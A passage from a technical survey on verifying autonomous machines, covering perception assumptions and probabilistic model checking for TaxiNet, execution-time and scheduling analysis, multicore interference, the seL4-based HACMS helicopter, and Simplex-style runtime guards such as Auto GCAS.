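Engineers can also work out the requirement from the other parts of the system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start with a model of TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's motion. They first check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is exact, which exposes errors in the controller itself. Then they allow any estimate at any time and work backwards from the dangerous states to find the estimates that lead there. Excluding only these gives the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the aircraft safe in this model, so any network that doesn't meet it can lead the aircraft into a dangerous state.

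The result is more lenient than an accuracy score. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centre line and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right. The model distinguishes three positions and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. Three are safe: the correct one, "right of the line, heading straight" and "near the line, heading right". All three make the controller turn left, but an accuracy test would count the last two as errors.

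Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, for the same reason that nobody can specify its pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore suggest using the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate it. The monitor needs a version that refers only to estimates, since the true position is unknown during operation. The computation is manageable, since the version for 303 possible estimates has 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate. However, the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, more slowly if the network is more accurate.

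The monitor's task is also easier in this simplified model, because the starting position and the commands fully determine where the aircraft is. The monitor can in effect track it without the camera. Wind and uneven ground make a real aircraft drift, and a monitor that allowed for this would have to intervene sooner.

### From counted errors to a probability

A less strict approach accepts that the network will make mistakes and calculates how often they lead to danger. A confusion matrix counts, for each true state, how often the network gives each estimate. In the closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 pictures to build one for TaxiNet's headings:

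| True heading | Pictures | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, and similar ones for position, are used as the probabilities of each estimate. A small random component can then replace the camera and network in the model, however large the network is. The probabilistic model checker PRISM combines this component with the controller and the motion and computes the probability of reaching a dangerous state.

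The first two steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight should keep going straight, but in 30.4% of pictures the network estimates that it is heading left. With position errors included, the controller steers right with a probability of 26.6%, which puts the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the probability that another wrong estimate makes it steer right again is 3.7%, and this second turn takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

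The percentages are estimates. With 7,035 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the 67.5% runs from about 66.4% to 68.6%, assuming the pictures are independent samples, which successive frames of a film are not. If the pictures came in groups of ten near-copies, the interval would be about three times as wide.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of a violation, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, but the interval calculation got no further than four steps within two hours. To reach four steps, they left out every type of error that never occurred in the data. One such error is perceiving an aircraft at the far left of the taxiway as being to the right of the centre line, which could make the controller steer it off the edge. The data contain only 398 pictures from the far left, so even with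 no such error among them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. In a shorter calculation that they could run with and without the unobserved errors, including them hardly changed the interval.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) represents uncertainty about the detector as an interval of possible detection probabilities in each region of the state space, and proves that the resulting estimate of safety is conservative at a stated confidence level. All the intervals have to be correct at once, so each one needs a higher confidence level than the overall estimate. With 100 regions and an overall level of 95%, each interval has to hold with 99.95% confidence, which requires more data or wider intervals.

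### Three misses in a row

The TaxiNet model draws a new estimate at every step, independently of the previous error. But a shadow that makes the aircraft seem to be heading left may still be there in the next picture. If each wrong estimate lasted two steps, the probability of a violation would be 27% instead of 1%.

Suppose an obstacle detector misses 2% of frames, every encounter lasts three frames, and a collision follows if the detector misses all three. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.02³, or 8 collisions per million encounters. If the detector always misses either all three frames or none, it is 2 in 100, which is 2,500 times as many. Other patterns lie in between:

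| Pattern of misses | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| independent | 8 |
| 10% of misses lead to another miss in the next frame | 200 |
| misses only in the dark (5% of encounters), where the detector misses 40% of frames independently | 3,200 |
| 50% of misses lead to another miss in the next frame | 5,000 |
| all three frames or none | 20,000 |

The detector misses 2% of frames in every row, so a test on shuffled single images can't distinguish these cases. Testers have to keep the frames in order and count how often one miss follows another. Out of 1,000 misses, about 20 should be followed by another miss if the misses are independent, but about 500 in the fourth row. This comparison needs far less data than confirming the collision rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that there are no more than 8 collisions per million encounters, testers would need about 375,000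 encounters without a triple miss.

Testers also need to count misses per obstacle, because an overall miss rate of 2% may mean that the detector misses the same one person in 50 every time. They should vary the likely common causes of misses, for example by repeating the same encounters at night, in low sun and with a dirty lens, because daytime recordings cannot show that misses are independent at night.

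Without evidence that perception errors are independent from one frame to the next, it is safer to assume that they persist. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian's coat and the light on it barely change between frames, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. Uber's software in Tempe misjudged a woman's path for several seconds. Separate sensors can also fail together. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 2% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.04% of the time, but heavy rain can impair both at once and raise that rate.

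Simulation with random errors also tends to miss persistent ones. Lin and colleagues studied a rover that estimates its position from camera images in the dark, with an error that can grow by 10 cm per second along each axis until the rover switches on its headlights. They simulated 10,000 runs with randomly drawn errors from each starting state on a grid. These runs missed many unsafe states that the worst-case computation found, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst case can include errors that stay in the same direction. The computation also showed how long the rover can safely drive with its lights off. It doesn't assume that errors are independent, but its results depend on the error bound being correct.

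### When conditions leave the data set

A guarantee based on a data set holds only if the network errs in operation as often as it did on these pictures. Here, the guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. If the light changes, the network's error rate may change too, and the calculated limit would then no longer apply.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how much this matters for TaxiNet. They divided the pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line in 40 steps, if it starts on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%:

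| Light in steps 1 to 20 | Light in steps 21 to 40 | Probability of straying |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| drawn again at every step | drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses all the pictures together, as if the light could change randomly from step to step. From its 30.7% alone, a reader can't tell that the system works fairly well in daylight but fails more than half the time in the dark. An engineer with only bright pictures would have calculated 3.0%, but the true figure on a dark taxiway would be 18 times as high.

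Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change in an unpredictable order. If the probability of failure is at most ε during a stretch in any listed condition, and the aircraft ends each stretch in a state from which the same limit applies, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and 100 stretches, the bound is already 63%, so the rule is useful only if ε is very small. It doesn't cover conditions that aren't on the list.

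A conditional guarantee is still useful for deciding where a machine may operate. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and removes some of them whenever the safety proof fails. For an automated landing system, the procedure produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which landing is safe. These ranges can become part of the system's operational design domain.

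Recognising unfamiliar images is a separate problem, and Mitra and colleagues list combining detectors for such images with probabilistic perception models as future work. A related check for TaxiNet looks for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors on earlier test pictures. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 pictures. The heading was correct for 70% of all the pictures and 76% of those that remained. According to the published counts, however, the check caught only 34% of the pictures with a wrong heading class, and 42% of the pictures it rejected had the right one. Because it learned its patterns from known errors, it may not respond to a new kind of picture.

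When the check rejects a picture, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each picture has an independent 17.9% chance of failing the check, so the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if fog causes the first failure, it will probably cause the other nine too.

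## Deadlines and the computer on board

A machine that may take ten pictures before it accepts one also reacts later, and lateness alone can break a safety proof. The proof for the braking vehicle depends on T, the length of a decision cycle. With T = 0.1 s and a speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle may choose its acceleration freely if the obstacle is at least 11.41 m away. With T = 0.5 s, the same formula gives:

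10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + (10 + 2 × 0.5)²/(2 × 5) = 17.35 m

If engineers know about the longer cycle, they can use the longer distance and the proof still holds. The danger arises when a computer that they expect to issue a command every 0.1 s occasionally takes 0.5 s. If the vehicle starts to accelerate 11.41 m from the obstacle and gets no new command for half a second, it is then 6.16 m away and moving at 11 m/s. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). The proof therefore needs an upper limit on the computing time, because a good average doesn't rule out an occasional long delay.

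### The longest run of a program

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run without interruption on a given processor, over all inputs and starting states of the hardware. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues point out in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that no method can bound this time for every program, because such a method would also have to decide whether each program ever ends. Programmers of real-time systems therefore limit every loop and recursion in advance.

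According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the common method in industry is to run the program many times and record the longest running time. This usually gives too low a value. Suppose a routine compares the planned path with each detected obstacle and needs 20 microseconds per obstacle. If the test drives never produce more than 30 obstacles, the longest measured time is 0.6 ms. But if the obstacle list has room for 200 entries, the routine can take 4 ms, while a 50% safety margin on the measured value would allow only 0.9 ms.

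Static analysis examines the program without running it. A tool reconstructs all possible paths from the machine code, determines how many times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to bound the time each instruction takes. The longest path gives an upper bound on the execution time. This bound is never too low if the processor model is right, but it may be too high, because the longest path may be one that no input can trigger.

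Modelling the processor is difficult because the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending largely on whether its data are already in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. When the analysis tool can't determine whether an access will be fast or slow, assuming the slow case isn't always safe. On one Motorola processor, a fast access can make the whole program slower because it gives the processor time to predict which way the program will branch and to load instructions for that branch. If the prediction is wrong, those instructions have displaced useful ones from the cache. The tool therefore has to follow both cases, which can produce a very large number of states.

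### Three tasks on one processor

Several programs usually share a processor. Suppose a vehicle's computer runs three tasks, and each must finish before it is due to start again:

| Task | Priority | Longest computing time | Starts every |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard, which checks for danger | high | 1 ms | 5 ms |
| control, which steers and brakes | medium | 3 ms | 10 ms |
| planner | low | 25 ms | 50 ms |

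The scheduler always runs the waiting task with the highest priority and interrupts any lower one. Response-time analysis calculates how long a task can take from its start signal to its end, including these interruptions. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give the formula

r = C + B + Σ ⌈r/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

Here C is the task's own worst-case execution time, and B is the longest it may have to wait for data that a lower-priority task has locked. The sum covers every task j with a higher priority. Such a task starts at most ⌈r/Tⱼ⌉ times during the response time r, where the brackets mean rounding up, and takes up to Cⱼ each time.

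Because r is on both sides, the calculation starts with a low estimate and repeats until the value stops changing. For the planner, without any locks:

| Round | Planner needs 25 ms | Planner needs 26 ms |
|---|---|---|
| start | 25 | 26 |
| 1 | 25 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 39 | 26 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 41 |
| 2 | 25 + 8 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 45 | 26 + 9 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 50 |
| 3 | 25 + 9 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 49 | 26 + 10 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 51, too late |
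| 4 | 25 + 10 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 50 | |
| 5 | 50, no change | |

If the planner needs 25 ms of computing time, it finishes exactly on time. If it needs 26 ms, it finishes after 55 ms, because the guard and the control task both start again at 50 ms and run first.

In this example, the planner misses its deadline only when the total load exceeds 100%, but in general a task can miss its deadline at a lower load. In a variant of an example from Audsley and colleagues, the highest-priority task needs 4 ms every 50 ms, the next needs 2 ms every 9 ms, and the lowest needs 5 ms every 20 ms and must finish within 12 ms. The processor is busy only 55% of the time, but the lowest-priority task can take 13 ms to finish, which is 1 ms past its deadline.

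If the control task sometimes has to wait up to 1 ms for a sensor message, two of its runs can start less than 10 ms apart. The corrected formula uses (r + Jⱼ)/Tⱼ, where Jⱼ is the longest such wait, and the planner's response time rises from 50 to 54 ms.

A safety proof can use the fact that the guard finishes within 1 ms and the control task within 4 ms, however long the planner takes. This holds only if the planner never locks data those two tasks need. If the planner can lock the obstacle list for 5 ms, the guard may need 6 ms and miss its deadline.

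Even when every task meets its deadline, the system as a whole may respond too slowly. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) therefore sets deadlines for the whole path from sensor to actuator. Suppose new data arrive just after the planner has read its inputs. The data wait up to 50 ms for the planner to start again, and the planner then takes up to 50 ms to produce a plan. If the control task has also just read its inputs, the plan waits another 10 ms and then takes up to 4 ms to have an effect. The total delay can reach 114 ms, which exceeds the 0.1 s assumed in the braking proof, so the vehicle needs another 20 cm to stop.

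The permitted delay also depends on speed. If an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, the braking vehicle has 0.67 s to react at 10 m/s, but only 0.17 s at 13 m/s.

### Searches that take longest in a crowd

Decision software is hard to fit into this analysis because its search time depends on the situation. Suppose the planner decides whether to go before or after each nearby road user, and needs 0.1 ms to examine each combination. Three road users give 8 combinations, which take 0.8 ms. Eight road users give 256 combinations, which take 25.6 ms, so the planner misses its deadline. With ten, the search takes 102 ms. Someone is also most likely to step out at short range in these crowded scenes. The Remote Agent's planner had the same weakness.

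The rest of an autonomous machine must keep running when the planner or cameras are late. In the self-driving car pipeline described in *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (2021), the control module must issue a command every 10 ms even if perception is late, in which case the car is in effect driving blind.

An anytime planner first produces a simple usable plan and then improves it until time runs out. In 25 ms it can examine 250 combinations, about a quarter of those possible with ten road users, so the car may wait at a junction when it could have gone. Engineers still have to prove that the first plan is safe and always ready in time.

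With a time budget, the scheduler stops the planner after 25 ms, finished or not. This protects other tasks from an overrun, but an ordinary search that is stopped early may produce no plan, and the machine must then use an older plan or stop safely. Most of the reserved time is also wasted on a quiet road, where the planner needs only 0.8 ms.

Designers can also make the machine behave in a way that allows for delays. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) considers a learned driving agent with unpredictable delays. Such an agent can avoid collisions by driving slowly and braking early, but it then does so even when there is no delay.

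### Cores that share a memory

Isolating the critical tasks is harder on a multicore processor. Priorities protect the guard from a planner on the same core, but a planner on another core runs at the same time and competes with the guard for main memory.

The computer's main memory consists of banks that work in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to queue. In the worst case, every request needs a different row of one bank. Each request then takes about 60 nanoseconds and delivers 64 bytes, which gives a bandwidth of about 1.07 GB/s. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured 1.04 GB/s in this case on a Jetson Orin AGX, a small computer often used in robots. Its advertised peak bandwidth is 204.8 GB/s, so only about 0.5% of the peak is guaranteed.

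Sullivan and colleagues then ran a program that reads a large array while hostile programs on three other cores wrote to a single bank. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the first program became 88 times slower, although the hostile programs wrote less than 440 MB/s. Normal software rarely concentrates its traffic like this, so the result does not predict the slowdown in a car. But a guard that needs 1 ms every 5 ms misses its deadline if it becomes more than five times slower, so a proof has to rule out a slowdown of that size.

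One remedy is to limit how much memory traffic the other cores may cause. On a simulated four-core processor, a combined limit of 53 MB/s on three cores kept the slowdown of the protected program to about 10%. Without a limit, programs that spread their reads over all banks had moved more than 5 GB/s. Sullivan and colleagues therefore designed a circuit that applies the limit to each bank separately, though engineers can't add it to an existing chip. With it, ordinary programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under the overall limit, and the protected program was at most 13% slower than when running alone.

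Isolation also requires deciding how much memory bandwidth and cache each task gets. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) describes a task's worst-case execution time as a function of these shares. Giving the guard a larger share can therefore lengthen the planner's worst-case execution time.

In aviation, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European regulator EASA, asks manufacturers to identify every interference channel, meaning any property of the platform through which programs may disturb each other. The full set of objectives applies to the two most critical of the three software levels covered. If a manufacturer has verified that the platform keeps programs apart in both resources and time, it may determine each program's execution time separately. Otherwise it must either show that interference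 is under control for that program, or analyse its execution time and confirm the result by testing with all the software running. Following the guidance is one accepted way to comply with the rules, but it is not mandatory. The American counterpart is the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

Some techniques that suit autonomous machines fit this guidance badly. *TAPAS* (2026) adjusts a perception system's frame rate to the complexity of the scene and assigns its neural networks to groups of cores during operation. EASA's guidance assumes that programs stay on the cores they received at start-up, so a manufacturer would have to justify such changes separately. EASA also exempts cores linked only by conventional aircraft data buses and graphics processors under another core's control. Engineers should still examine interference on a chip where the graphics processor shares main memory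 with the other cores. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) extends the analysis to such accelerators.

### Execution-time bounds for neural networks

An ordinary feed-forward network performs almost the same arithmetic for every image, so its running time should be easier to bound than that of a search. In practice, the time still varies. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) cites research on neural networks for driving that examined six influences on running time, including the input data, the hardware and the software that runs the network.

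*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) shows how to translate a trained network into simple C code and divide it among several processor cores. The team, which includes Airbus engineers, avoids graphics processors because it considers aviation not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. A static analysis tool bounds each layer's execution time, and a fixed schedule sets which core computes each layer and when the cores exchange data.

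For an image network, the bound fell by only 8%, from 29.0 billion cycles on one core to 26.8 billion on four. Two large layers that the schedule doesn't divide account for 83% of the original time. In the part with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%, but the measured time on a real four-core chip fell by only 31%, because cores had to wait for each other.

These figures are not yet a guarantee for that chip. The static tool doesn't support the chip, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the bounds for a different, simpler one. They also did not analyze memory interference, but allowed for it with a margin. In one of ten measured runs, one layer took far longer than usual, and a bound has to cover such delays.

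*MultiVic* (2025) instead changes the processor itself. Each core computes from its own local memory, and a managing core delivers the data on a schedule fixed in advance. Main memory is the only source of variation in timing, and the schedule assumes its worst case. Engineers can add up the time bounds of the parts because the design has no timing anomalies like the one in the Motorola processor.

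*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) looks for ways to keep networks on a graphics processor from delaying each other. This matters more when several different networks process the same image and vote on the result. Voting can correct a wrong answer, but the networks may compete for the same processor. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats late answers and unstable answers as separate failures and proposes measuring both before a medical device goes on the market.

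### Clocks in a model

Response-time analysis covers the time each task takes, but errors can also arise from how tasks wait for each other. Timed automata can represent this waiting. They are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks.

Suppose the planner reports each finished plan, and a watchdog stops the vehicle if it hears nothing for more than 60 ms. The planner starts every 50 ms and finishes 10 to 50 ms later. Its automaton has a clock x, which restarts with each planning cycle, and the watchdog has a clock y, which restarts with each report. UPPAAL, a model checker developed at the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, can check the property

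A[] not Watchdog.alarm

which means that no possible run ever reaches the alarm. The check fails. If one plan is ready after 10 ms and the next takes the full 50 ms, the reports are 90 ms apart. Each task has met its deadline, but the vehicle stops for no reason. With a limit of 90 ms, the property holds, though the watchdog now notices a real failure later.

UPPAAL groups clock values into zones, such as "y is between 0 and 40 ms ahead of x", and computes how whole zones change instead of stepping through each millisecond. This makes the search finite, but the number of zones can grow very quickly with more clocks and tasks.

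A clock that measures a task's computing time has to pause while another task interrupts it, and such stopwatches make the reachability problem undecidable. Engineers can avoid stopwatches by calculating the response times first and entering them in the model as fixed limits, as in the example.

### From the model to the machine code

All these models can be correct while the program on board does something else. Selvaraj and colleagues, for example, checked hand-made translations of the lane-change software. The most thorough way to rule this out is to prove that the specification permits every behaviour of the code. Any safety property of the specification then also holds for the code.

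A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and processor time. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how a proof assistant checked that the 10,000 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel follow their specification. Further proofs show that a program cannot gain more access rights than its configuration allows, and cannot change data or read another program's data without permission. For one processor family, ARMv7, the proof extends to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. Researchers have also bounded the kernel's worst-case execution time.

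DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013, professional attackers showed that they could crash or divert the original version of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized autonomous helicopter. Boeing's engineers then moved the helicopter's mission computer software onto seL4 and split it into isolated parts. They left the camera software in an ordinary Linux system, which they expected to have security holes, and gave that system only a narrow connection to the other parts.

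In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attackers knew all the code and had full control of the camera's Linux system from the start. They compromised some parts but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls. The flight is strong evidence that isolation works in a real aircraft, because the attackers had far better access than an outsider normally has.

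The proof covers much less than the whole helicopter. It assumes that the hardware works as described. Only a model of the program that sets up the isolated parts has been verified, and the proofs of the communication code don't cover every type of connection. The link to the security argument for the whole aircraft is also still informal. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, seL4 ran only on the mission computer of HACMS's smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter, while the flight controller used another verified system.

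Protection against unauthorised changes also does not guarantee that the guard will run on time. A hostile program on another core could stay within its access rights and still slow the guard by using the same memory bank. The helicopter was less exposed to this because a separate computer controlled its flight.

The proof also doesn't show that the helicopter makes good decisions. The compromised camera system could still send false data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. No proof about the kernel can show whether that check would reject a false but plausible position, because that depends on the mission software.

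## Guards and fallbacks that act during operation

Software that runs on time and in isolation can still make bad decisions. When the decision layer is too large to prove, or changes too often, engineers add a runtime guard, a small trusted program that watches the machine and overrides unsafe commands. They then need to prove only the guard and the fallback, which is the simple behaviour the guard switches to. Like the proof of a control envelope, this proof stays valid when the decision layer changes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof also gets no harder as the decision layer grows.

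### A simple program that supervises a complex one

Lui Sha set out the idea in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, regardless of how the fast program sorts.

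Often nobody can determine whether a steering command is the correct one, so Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks the state the command would lead to. It combines an unverified complex controller with a simple backup controller and a switching rule. The rule allows any command from the complex controller, correct or not, as long as the backup could still take over safely afterwards.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated new software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary one can handle.

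The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* and the timing analyses for the guard task address the first two conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one operating system, a crash of that system also stops the backup.

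### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states in which no harm has occurred yet from states that are safe. A car heading at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A guard that only checks whether harm has occurred therefore acts too late to prevent it.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set R for a particular backup controller. R contains no dangerous states, and if the backup takes over in any state in R, the machine stays in R from then on. A better backup therefore gives a larger R. If the braking vehicle's backup is full braking at 5 m/s², R contains the states in which the gap is at least v²/10, which is 10 m at 10 m/s.

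The computer decides only once per cycle, so the machine must still be in R when the next decision comes. The complex controller may act freely in the smaller set

F = {x in R : for every command and every permitted disturbance, the machine avoids danger for one cycle and ends the cycle in R}

Let R be the set of recoverable states, and let F be the set of states from which the machine stays in R whatever the complex controller does for one more cycle. The guard lets the complex controller run inside F and switches to the backup everywhere else. By induction, the machine never leaves R.

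*Certified Control* (2021) describes the boundary of the recovery region itself as the switching condition. That is right only if the guard can react instantly. Suppose the vehicle is exactly at the guard's limit at 10 m/s, so the guard does nothing yet. The vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for one cycle of 0.1 seconds, and then the guard brakes fully:

| The guard brakes when the gap is less than | Gap when braking starts | Speed at the obstacle |
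|---|---|---|
| 5 m, where the danger looks near | 3.99 m | 8.0 m/s (29 km/h) |
| 10 m, the boundary of R | 8.99 m | 3.8 m/s (14 km/h) |
| 11.414 m, the boundary of F | 10.404 m | the vehicle stops in time |

The guard in the second row is only one cycle late. A common remedy, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, is to shrink R by the most the state can change in one time step.

A guard can also test the proposed command instead of assuming the worst one, using the control envelope from the motion proof as a filter. At a gap of 11.1 m, for example, it can let the planner hold its speed even though full acceleration would be unsafe.

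### Switching and correcting

Suppose the gap is 11.206 m, the speed is 10 m/s, and the planner requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². A Simplex guard responds by braking at 5 m/s². Once the vehicle has slowed, the guard returns control to the planner, which accelerates until the guard brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators and be unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the vehicle coming to a stop.

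Another remedy is a guard that selects the safe command closest to the requested one. Here it would reduce the acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s², a much smaller intervention. But after that cycle the gap is 10.201 m, exactly the braking distance at the new speed of 10.1 m/s, so the vehicle must brake fully in the next cycle anyway. Practical guards of this kind therefore also limit how fast the safety margin may shrink, so the vehicle slows down gradually. They need derivatives of the equations of motion and usually more computing power than a switch.

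The choice between these designs is still open. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for computers with few resources, because filters may chatter too, designs that blend two controllers are difficult to certify, and reachability analysis during operation requires a lot of computation. It adds that switching rules with precomputed formulas need little computation but become overcautious when the underlying safety certificates are restrictive.

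### A checked way out for every plan

For a complicated machine, R may be impossible to write as a formula. The guard can instead simulate the backup from the current state. The state is recoverable if the simulated path avoids all dangers and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe, such as standing still in a clear spot. This takes much less preparation than computing all of R, and it adapts more easily to new obstacles. But the simulation must predict the backup's path accurately, and most simulations check only separate moments. At 400 knots, points 0.1 seconds apart are about 20 m apart, so the guard could miss an obstacle between them unless it adds a margin.

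*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a proof that the backup controller is safe, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands.

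Self-driving cars can use the same principle. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, needs 10 m to stop, and makes a new plan every 0.5 seconds. Each plan consists of 5 m of normal driving followed by a stop, so it needs 15 m of free road. With 18 m free, the guard accepts the plan. Half a second later only 13 m are free, so the guard rejects the next plan, and the car makes the stop from the previous plan with 3 m to spare. The guard also rejects a plan if checking it takes too long. The car therefore always has a checked plan that ends in a complete stop, provided that it had one at the start and that the road it counted as free stays free.

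Other road users may move into that road, so *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) calculates everywhere they could reach without breaking traffic rules. The method verifies the planned trajectory and a fail-safe manoeuvre against these areas. In critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This is strong evidence that the guard does not rely on the planner. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the method guarantees only that the car does not cause accidents.

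### Monitors and shields derived from a model

A programmer who writes a guard by hand may get the condition wrong. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives the condition from the proved model in differential dynamic logic, and the derivation is a proof. One kind of ModelPlex monitor checks the controller's output. For the braking vehicle, it would check that the chosen acceleration lies within the control envelope and brake if it does not.

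Another kind of monitor checks the vehicle by comparing each measured state with the previous one to determine whether the model allows that change. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the vehicle slows too little in one cycle, and the monitor raises an alarm because the proof no longer applies. As long as there is no alarm, the safety proof also holds for the real vehicle. However, the alarm comes after the deviation, when the vehicle may already be too close to stop. ModelPlex can therefore also check in advance whether the vehicle would stay safe under a deviation of limited size, which requires the vehicle to keep larger distances.

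Guards for learning systems are often shields. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so early in training it will try dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes how to synthesize a shield from a safety requirement in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. If the corridor robot were a learner and tried to keep its speed near a doorway, the shield would block that action even though it hits nobody by itself, because a passer-by could step out and be hit.

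The shield works during and after training, whatever the program has learned, but only if the simplified model includes everything that could lead to danger. A program that has always trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so its good behavior is not a reason to remove the shield later.

### Auto GCAS

The best-documented guard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to less than 8,000 ft in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the student's aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive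 less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by GPS and scans a digital terrain map around its present and predicted position. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately. When that path touches the terrain profile, which includes a safety buffer, the autopilot takes over. The Air Force Reserve Command describes the recovery as an abrupt roll to upright and a nominal 5 g pull until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain. Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the complex controller. Its developers chose one fixed manoeuvre for the F-16, instead of calculating the best escape each time, so they could verify it beforehand. Pilots also recognise the manoeuvre from their training.

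The developers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. In a 1995 study to decide how late the system could act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. An automatic recovery is not considered a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the student's average rate of descent, an aircraft loses about 1,350 ft in 1.5 seconds.

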